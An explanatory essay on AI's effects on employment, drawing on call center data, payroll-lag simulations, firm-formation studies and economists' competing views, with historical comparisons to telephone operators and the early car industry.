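Customer service is one of the jobs most exposed to AI, and call centers employ millions of people with modest qualifications. The closest parallel is the telephone operator. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call center workers who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Many displaced telephone operators also moved to lower-paying occupations.

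In the Philippines, which has one of the largest call center industries, the contact center association counted 1.68 million full-time workers, 4 percent more than before (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and took in $40 billion in 2025, and that the worry there is about entry-level openings.

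Both sets of figures can be right. If an American bank closes a call center with 1,000 workers and opens one in Manila with 600, the world loses 400 jobs and the Philippines gains 600. AI may encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that workers can serve foreign customers more easily when software removes the language barrier. For Filipino workers, AI would then resemble the railroad, which made horses more useful before trucks replaced them.

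The growth appears to be slowing. Fortune reports industry data in which Philippine employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, or 7 to 8 percent a year, compared with 4 percent in the association's latest count. Ammachchi (2026) also finds in *The Philippine Paradox* that job growth is slowing while export revenue is still rising. The series cover slightly different industries, and the association has an interest in reassuring its members' clients, so the exact rates matter less than the direction. A 5 percent fall in under three years is also mild compared with the losses of young telephone operators, more than half of whose jobs disappeared as soon as their city switched to dial.

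### Counting new AI jobs

No official count of new AI occupations exists, and the Census Bureau's index of job titles has had no full update since 2018. Estimates for 2026 have to rely on job postings and online profiles, and most of that data comes from companies that sell it.

Esposito and Zhang report that, according to Revelio's tracker, the number of people in AI-related roles grew 19 percent between November 2022 and the late summer of 2026, compared with 3 percent for all other roles. The importance of this difference depends on how many AI-related roles there were to begin with. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 workers had AI-related roles in 2022, a 19 percent rise would add about two jobs, while a 3 percent rise among the other 990 would add about 30.

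Another weakness of profiles is that people write their own. A data analyst who adds "AI" to a job title appears in the figures as a new AI worker while doing the same work, much as some laundry deliverymen probably became "chauffeurs" in the 1930 census. Companies that advertise AI jobs may also want to attract investors' attention, and a posting doesn't always lead to a hire.

Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia studied nearly all American job postings up to March 2025, without needing to define an AI job. They found that after ChatGPT came out, postings for routine roles that are easy to automate fell 13 percent, while postings for analytical, technical and creative roles rose 20 percent. These are mostly existing occupations, so the result shows demand moving between kinds of work more than new kinds appearing.

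The most clearly new work may be training AI systems. Laboratories pay experts to write example answers and grade the systems' attempts. One vendor pays about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Esposito and Zhang estimate that all this work amounts to tens of thousands of full-time jobs, a small number in a country with well over 100 million workers. Both are affiliated with micro1, a company in this business, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work, though their estimate here is modest.

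In 1910, about fifteen years after Americans began buying cars, the census found 46,000 people driving motor vehicles for a living and 21,000 operatives in car factories. The numbers became large only in the following decade. One would therefore expect small counts of new work four years after ChatGPT, whether AI eventually creates many jobs or few.

### Why payroll data show losses first

Esposito and Zhang argue that payroll data record the work a new technology removes sooner than the work it creates. When AI can answer some of an established software company's support requests, the company needs fewer hours of staff time almost at once, and its payroll reflects this. Someone using the same AI to build a new product may work alone for a year, without a salary, while testing the product and looking for buyers. That work will not appear in payroll statistics until the first hire.

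The ADP study is especially likely to miss the second kind of work because its main sample includes only firms that were in the data for the whole period, which excludes companies founded since 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap for young workers when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they note that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

To see how much the delay could matter, Esposito and Zhang simulated the hours that employers pay for. In their model economy, AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient and starting a project 25 percent easier, but sales of existing products take time to grow and new products take time to develop.

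| Case | Lowest point for paid hours | Back to the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| The efficiency gain arrives all at once | −4.6% | After about 3 years |
| It spreads over seven years | −0.23% | After about 7 years |
| It spreads over seven years, but statistics record new work one to three years late | −0.6% to −1.0% | After about 8 to 12 years |

The economy is the same in the last two rows, and the only difference is that the data in the last row are recorded late. Anyone reading those statistics would think the losses were three or four times as large as they were.

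The recovery depends on the model's assumption that AI improves once and then stops, which gives people time to catch up. If AI kept improving quickly, more losses would arrive before the earlier ones had been made up. The recovery also depends on how much leisure people take as they get richer. If they take more than the main version assumes, paid hours are still about half a percent lower after fifteen years, though living standards are higher.

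Esposito and Zhang support the model with data from the spread of computers. Firms founded in 1978 or later had 42 percent of American payroll jobs by 1998, while older firms had 5.7 million fewer than in 1978. These figures show how much new firms matter for jobs but little about the effect of computers, because young firms replace old ones in any twenty years. Their comparison of industries is more informative about computers. By 1982, older firms had lost more jobs in the industries where patents indicated more automation. The matching gain at newer firms appears only later and is too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

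#### New firms since ChatGPT

They then looked for the same pattern in government records of jobs gained and lost in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces already open before ChatGPT's release lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, and new workplaces added more jobs than that. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average, the loss was 14.7 percent. That 1.1-point difference is well within the 1.9-point margin of error, and workplace openings did not vary with exposure either.

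The null result fits the model's prediction for AI spreading over seven years, but it is also what the figures would show if AI had no effect on jobs, as Esposito and Zhang say. It is evidence against a sudden shock of the size they simulated, since a 4.6 percent fall in paid hours would be hard to miss. It can't rule out the losses among young workers, who are too small a group to noticeably change an industry's total.

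Esposito and Zhang cite two studies of how well AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm, and both found an increase in new businesses. Marchesi and Tang found that firm formation rose more than 10 percent after ChatGPT in the industries best suited to it. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20 percent more startups in the more exposed industries, along with faster growth in jobs and wages. The new firms tended to be smaller than earlier ones, which could mean that AI lets more people try starting a business or that a business now needs fewer people.

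The United States also gained 1.56 million firms without employees in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Multiplying the additional firms by their average receipts and dividing by average pay gives the equivalent of about 1.3 million jobs. That estimate is generous because most of these firms are part-time, and the count doesn't show how many of them AI helped create.

Car making also had an early burst of new firms, and the number of car makers peaked a year before the census counted those 21,000 operatives. The burst was a sign that an industry was forming, but nobody could have predicted from it how many people the industry would employ.

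### What happens if adoption is fast

Fast adoption matters because people need time to change occupations. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, studied how far workers can escape a fall in demand for their work. In Fan's model, people move most easily between jobs that need similar skills. It is easier for a bookkeeper to become a payroll clerk than a roofer. If a machine threatens only bookkeeping, bookkeepers can move to payroll work, but AI threatens both.

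Fan sorted occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they need and used the language model GPT-4o to classify 19,200 tasks by whether AI could do them. The model classified about a third as tasks AI could do. These tasks were concentrated in occupations with similar, mostly cognitive, skill requirements.

Fan then compared the gradual automation of recent decades with a hypothetical case in which AI catches up with its scale by 2030.

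| | Gradual adoption | AI catches up by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift in demand that workers absorb by changing occupation | About two-thirds | Less than a third at first |
| Share of wage losses that workers recover by moving | About half | About a third |

If staying in an affected occupation would cost a worker $9,000 a year, moving to another would recover about $4,500 in the gradual case and $3,000 in the fast one. The rest of the adjustment falls on pay in the affected occupations. These are averages, and a worker who finds a good new job quickly would do much better than one who doesn't.

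The simulation covers only existing occupations, so its results may be too pessimistic because they leave out new work, which helped most in the car era. They may also be too optimistic, since they rely on a 2024 model's assessment of which tasks AI can do, and that list has grown since.

Teamsters and telephone operators could at least look for work that the new machines did not affect, but many office workers won't have that option if Fan is right about how the threatened occupations cluster.

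### How economists read the evidence

Tawil sorts the main positions into three groups in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Some people expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, some expect changes over several decades, and some expect more new jobs than losses. The groups disagree about how fast companies will adopt AI and whether job creation will keep up.

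The economist Anton Korinek, among others, takes the first possibility seriously. He argues that if developers build AI with general human abilities, workers will not end up benefiting as they did from the Industrial Revolution, and labor may become "optional for the economy". The employment data so far neither support nor contradict this, because his prediction is about more capable systems than companies were using when the data were collected.

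Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that AI, directed by senior people, could do 95 percent of his work there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, which was mostly analysis and writing. He says it could not do the chair's job of briefing the president, testifying and persuading people. He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person council did under him. This is one person's estimate about an unusual office, but it fits the ADP results, in which the losses fell on beginners rather than experienced workers.

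Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu also start from tasks but are more reassuring. They argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to do together, so AI can take over one task without taking over the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Ten years later hospitals use hundreds of AI imaging products and can't find enough radiologists. Some of the demand comes from an ageing population, and radiologists also talk to doctors and sign reports. Railways increased demand for horses for decades, so ten years of strong demand for radiologists don't prove that their tasks will stay bundled.

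Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter *Noahpinion*, has argued that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power stays scarce. For example, people might still answer phones because the computers that could do it would be more valuable designing drugs. The argument would weaken if computing became cheap enough to do both at almost no cost, just as better tractors lowered the value of a horse's work.

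David Autor's research on job titles suggests a test for all of these views, which is whether employers pay people to do tasks that did not exist before. In the past, new titles paid a little more at first because few people had the skills. If the same happens with AI, there should be more jobs with new titles and extra pay, including for people without degrees. If Korinek's worry is justified, new tasks will appear, but AI will do them almost from the start.

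Esposito and Zhang propose dividing the paid hours in new activities by the hours that automation has removed. A ratio above one means that new work more than replaces the old. The hours removed are hard to measure because nobody can observe how many hours people would have worked without the technology. For 1990 to 2018, the ratio is 1.09 if losses are measured against overall job growth, and 2.92 if only outright falls in employment count.

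Two other observations would need fewer assumptions. The first is whether experienced workers in exposed occupations keep their jobs. Furman's view and the argument about bundles imply that most will, even if hiring of beginners stays low, while under Korinek's scenario the losses should spread from younger to older workers. The second is whether new firms hire as they grow. Firms that started between 1978 and 1993 still had, as a group, about 80 percent of their original jobs five years later, even after counting the jobs lost at firms that closed. Firms founded in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, will reach that age in 2028. If they have sales like those of earlier startups but far fewer employees, the rise in new businesses will have created much less work than the number of new firms suggests.
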